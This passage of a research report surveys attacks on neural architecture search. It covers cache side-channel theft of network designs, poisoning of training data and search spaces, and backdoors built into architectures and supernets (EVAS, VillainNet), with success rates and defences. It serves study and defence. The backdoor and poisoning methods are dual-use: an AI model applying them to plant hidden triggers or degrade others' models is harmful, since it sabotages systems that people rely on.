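The researchers tried this on two systems, MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU. MalConv, which detects malware from the raw bytes of a program, was designed by hand, so only ProxylessNAS-CPU tests the theft of a searched architecture. MalConv's list of operations allowed 20 wirings, and the timings ruled out all but one. ProxylessNAS-CPU is an image classifier meant to run fast on ordinary processors. It is too deep to try every wiring, but searched networks usually repeat a few blocks, so Hong and colleagues looked for recurring sequences of up to nine operations. They found nine candidate blocks and assembled them into 180,224 candidate networks, and the timings again ruled out all but one. Both reconstructions had 0% error, meaning every connection and layer size matched the original.

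Reconstructing ProxylessNAS-CPU took 12 CPU hours, which Hong and colleagues compare with 40,000 GPU hours for a search from scratch. This comparison overstates the saving, because the 40,000-hour figure is for NASNet. The ProxylessNAS search itself took 200 GPU hours, starting from an existing network, so the attack still saves a lot of computation.

The attack requires a virtual machine on the victim's physical computer and the same library version the victim uses. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker also knew the search space, including which layers it allowed and how long a block could be. Hong and colleagues considered these conditions realistic in the cloud. The attack recovers only the design, so the attacker still has to supply data and train the weights.

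### Defences and later attacks

Cloud providers could stop caches from leaking, but they would have to change their whole infrastructure. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed four changes to deep-learning libraries, all of which add noise to what the attacker sees. A library could pad its calculations with random numbers of zeros, though an attacker who watches many passes can average the noise away. It could add useless layers, but a few would delay the attacker by only some hours, and many would slow the victim's network. It could run independent operations in a new order each time, which would greatly increase the number of candidate architectures but use more memory. It could also run decoy networks alongside the real one, but this takes extra computation, and the real network's repeated pattern would still show up over many passes.

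Later researchers automated the attack and found other leaks. In *NASPY*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate side-channel recordings into a sequence of operations, including the separable and dilated convolutions that DARTS uses. Their two models got 3.2% and 11.3% of operations wrong, and further steps recovered the layer sizes and connections. If errors were independent, they would identify every operation in a 50-operation network about 20% of the time at the lower error rate and almost never at the higher one. An attacker may not need a perfect copy, though, because a network with one wrong convolution is probably about as accurate as the original.

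*EZClone* (2023) predicts architectures from summary statistics of GPU activity, so the attacker doesn't need a detailed record over time. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay used power and timing measurements to recover networks from NVDLA, an open-source chip design for running neural networks. Such leaks can also help an architecture's owner. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) describes how an owner can hide a watermark in an architecture found by neural architecture search, then check a suspicious model for that watermark through the cache.

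### How theft and poisoning compare

The 2024 poisoning preprint doesn't cite the theft paper, so the comparison is this report's own. Hong and colleagues did note in 2020 that knowing a victim's architecture makes it easier to poison or fool the victim's model. But they meant attacks on a finished network, while the later papers study attacks on the search that designs it.

Stealing an architecture reveals a finished design but doesn't make the victim's network perform any worse. Poisoning makes the search choose a worse architecture, which the attacker may never see. A thief needs to share a computer with the victim while the network runs, whereas a poisoner only needs to get bad data into the dataset before the search starts. Theft either reproduces a design or doesn't, and it succeeded on both systems, while the effects of poisoning are small on average and vary a lot between runs.

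Stealing a victim's architecture would add little to the poisoning attacks tested in 2024. The tailored attack assumed that the attacker knew the victim's search space, and a stolen architecture would reveal part of it, which could in principle help the attacker poison the victim's next search. But the tailored attack barely worked, and an attacker can use random wrong labels without knowing the search space.

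Both attacks matter only to the extent that searching finds a better design than picking one at random. If a searched design is 0.32 points better than a random one, as DARTS was on CIFAR-10 in 2024, a thief who wants accuracy could pick a random design and lose very little. The design can matter more on harder datasets. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) fully trained architectures from ten NAS methods, including random selection, and seven hand-designed networks. The table gives the accuracy of four of them. ImageNet32 is a set of small ImageNet pictures in 60 classes, WideResNet is a hand-designed network, and PC-DARTS is a variant of DARTS that needs less memory.

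| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.7% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| WideResNet | 96.8% | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| PC-DARTS | 96.9% | 77.4% | 74.7% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 81.7% | 76.6% |

The DARTS design beat the random one by 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on ImageNet32. PC-DARTS did worse than the random design on CIFAR-100 even without poisoning.

### Attacks along the pipeline

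In a typical automated machine learning project, developers collect data, define a search space, run the search, train the chosen design and deploy it. Coalson and colleagues' attacks poison the data, and Hong's 2020 attack happens at deployment. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the stages between.

In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, Robert Wu, Nayan Saxena and Rohan Jain added useless operations to the search space, the list of operations that the ENAS algorithm chooses from. ENAS trains a controller, a small network that proposes designs. The controller soon learns to avoid a single bad operation, so the researchers added many copies. One of their bad operations was a dropout layer that randomly erases 90% of the values passing through it. Six copies raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 25.33% to 34.68%, and 300 copies raised it to 82.07%.

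The clean error of 25.33% is far above the 3.2% that Pang and colleagues got from a fully trained ENAS design, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how much accuracy a fully trained network would lose. Anyone reading the list of operations would also be likely to notice 300 copies of a junk operation alongside five real ones. That objection is weaker for the follow-up, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, in which Saxena, Wu and Jain added only two operations and raised the error to as much as 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

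A search can also produce a fragile design without any tampering. Pang and colleagues attacked searched and hand-designed networks and found the searched ones easier to fool, to copy through queries, and to damage with wrong labels. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed at random, the searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. The wrong labels affected only the training of the finished designs, so this loss adds to any harm that bad data does to the search.

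Pang and colleagues think this happens because searches judge candidates before fully training them, which favors designs that learn quickly. Such designs have smoother and more consistent gradients, which attackers can also use. The cells also tend to be shallow and to contain too many skip connections. To test this, they made a DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections with convolutions. The success rate of an attack that alters images to force the least likely answer fell from 86.7% to 65.6%. However, the changes made the network more vulnerable to wrong labels in training, so a designer may have to choose which attack to guard against.

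Coalson and colleagues found that wrong labels push DARTS towards skip connections, and skip connections seem to make a network easier to attack. Poisoned labels may therefore make the victim's network less secure as well as less accurate, but this is a guess because the 2024 experiments measured only accuracy.

Many people skip the search and download a good architecture. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) used NAS to find architectures that are unusually easy to backdoor. A backdoored network gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. Backdoors are usually in the weights, so retraining on clean data should remove them. Their attack, EVAS, puts the weakness in the architecture instead and uses a separate network to generate a different trigger for each image.

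The researchers retrained their chosen architecture from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the old trigger generator still worked 64.57% of the time. The architecture accounts for only part of that, because the same procedure worked 31.15% of the time on an ordinary ResNet18 and 45.02% on one of two random architectures. The chosen architecture therefore added between about 20 and 33 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and only 5 to 14 on CIFAR-100. The weakness may also be easy to disrupt, since changing a single convolution in the design from 3×3 to 1×1 lowered the success rate from 87% to 54%.

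DARTS discards its supernet after the search, but some systems deploy the whole supernet and switch between the smaller networks inside it. A self-driving car might use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a fast one in clear weather. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor for such supernets that works only when the system selects a particular subnetwork. Because the subnetworks share weights, ordinary poisoning spreads a backdoor to nearly all of them, so VillainNet's training penalises the backdoor in subnetworks that differ from the target. On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images, the attack worked about 99% of the time in the target subnetwork.

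A defender who tested randomly chosen subnetworks would need to test 66 on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If each test has the same independent chance of success, a defender who stops after 66 will miss the backdoor about 37% of the time, and would need about 200 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the supernet's architecture and suggest that the attacker could get it with existing reverse-engineering methods, so stealing an architecture can be the first step of a poisoning attack.

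### Practical checks

Much of the researchers' own advice is for people who write search software. Hong and colleagues suggest adding noise to deep-learning libraries. Pang and colleagues suggest deeper cells with fewer skip connections, though they found that this was only a partial fix. The checks an ordinary user could run are inferred from the published results.

The most informative one is to train a few random architectures from the same search space and compare them with the searched one. Based on the 2024 figures, and assuming the accuracies of random architectures are normally distributed, an average clean DARTS design would usually beat at least four out of five random ones, while the average design from a search with 5% wrong labels would lose to all five. The comparison needs a test set with hand-checked labels, and fully training five architectures can take more compute than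 the search did. A standard hand-designed network is also worth including, since WideResNet beat most of the searched designs on CIFAR-100.

Looking at the cell costs nothing, and a normal cell made almost entirely of skip connections is a warning sign whatever the cause.

Repeating the search with different random starts shows how stable it is. A wide spread in the results, like the one that came with wrong labels in 2024, is a reason to check the dataset. A narrow spread proves little, because every run uses the same data. Repeating the search on a small dataset from a trusted source would be more useful. Coalson and colleagues found that even a search on handwritten digits could improve accuracy on photographs, which suggests that users could search on a small, carefully labeled dataset and keep the large, messy one for the final training. Bad data in the large set then couldn't affect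 the design, though it could still harm the weights.

A label audit can use a small sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 images has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 63%, but label flipping at that level had no clear effect on the search. An audit would miss clean-label poison, which did little harm to DARTS in 2024.

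Finally, users should control who can change the data and the search space, and keep a record of changes. The search space deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is a short list that takes only a few minutes to read, and two bad entries were enough to ruin an ENAS search. Users should be equally careful with downloaded architectures and supernets. For a supernet, it makes sense to test the subnetworks that the system will select before sampling others at random, since a backdoor in a subnetwork that never runs can do no harm. A company worried about theft can rent a whole physical machine, which removes the shared cache that Hong's attack needs, though not every other side channel.
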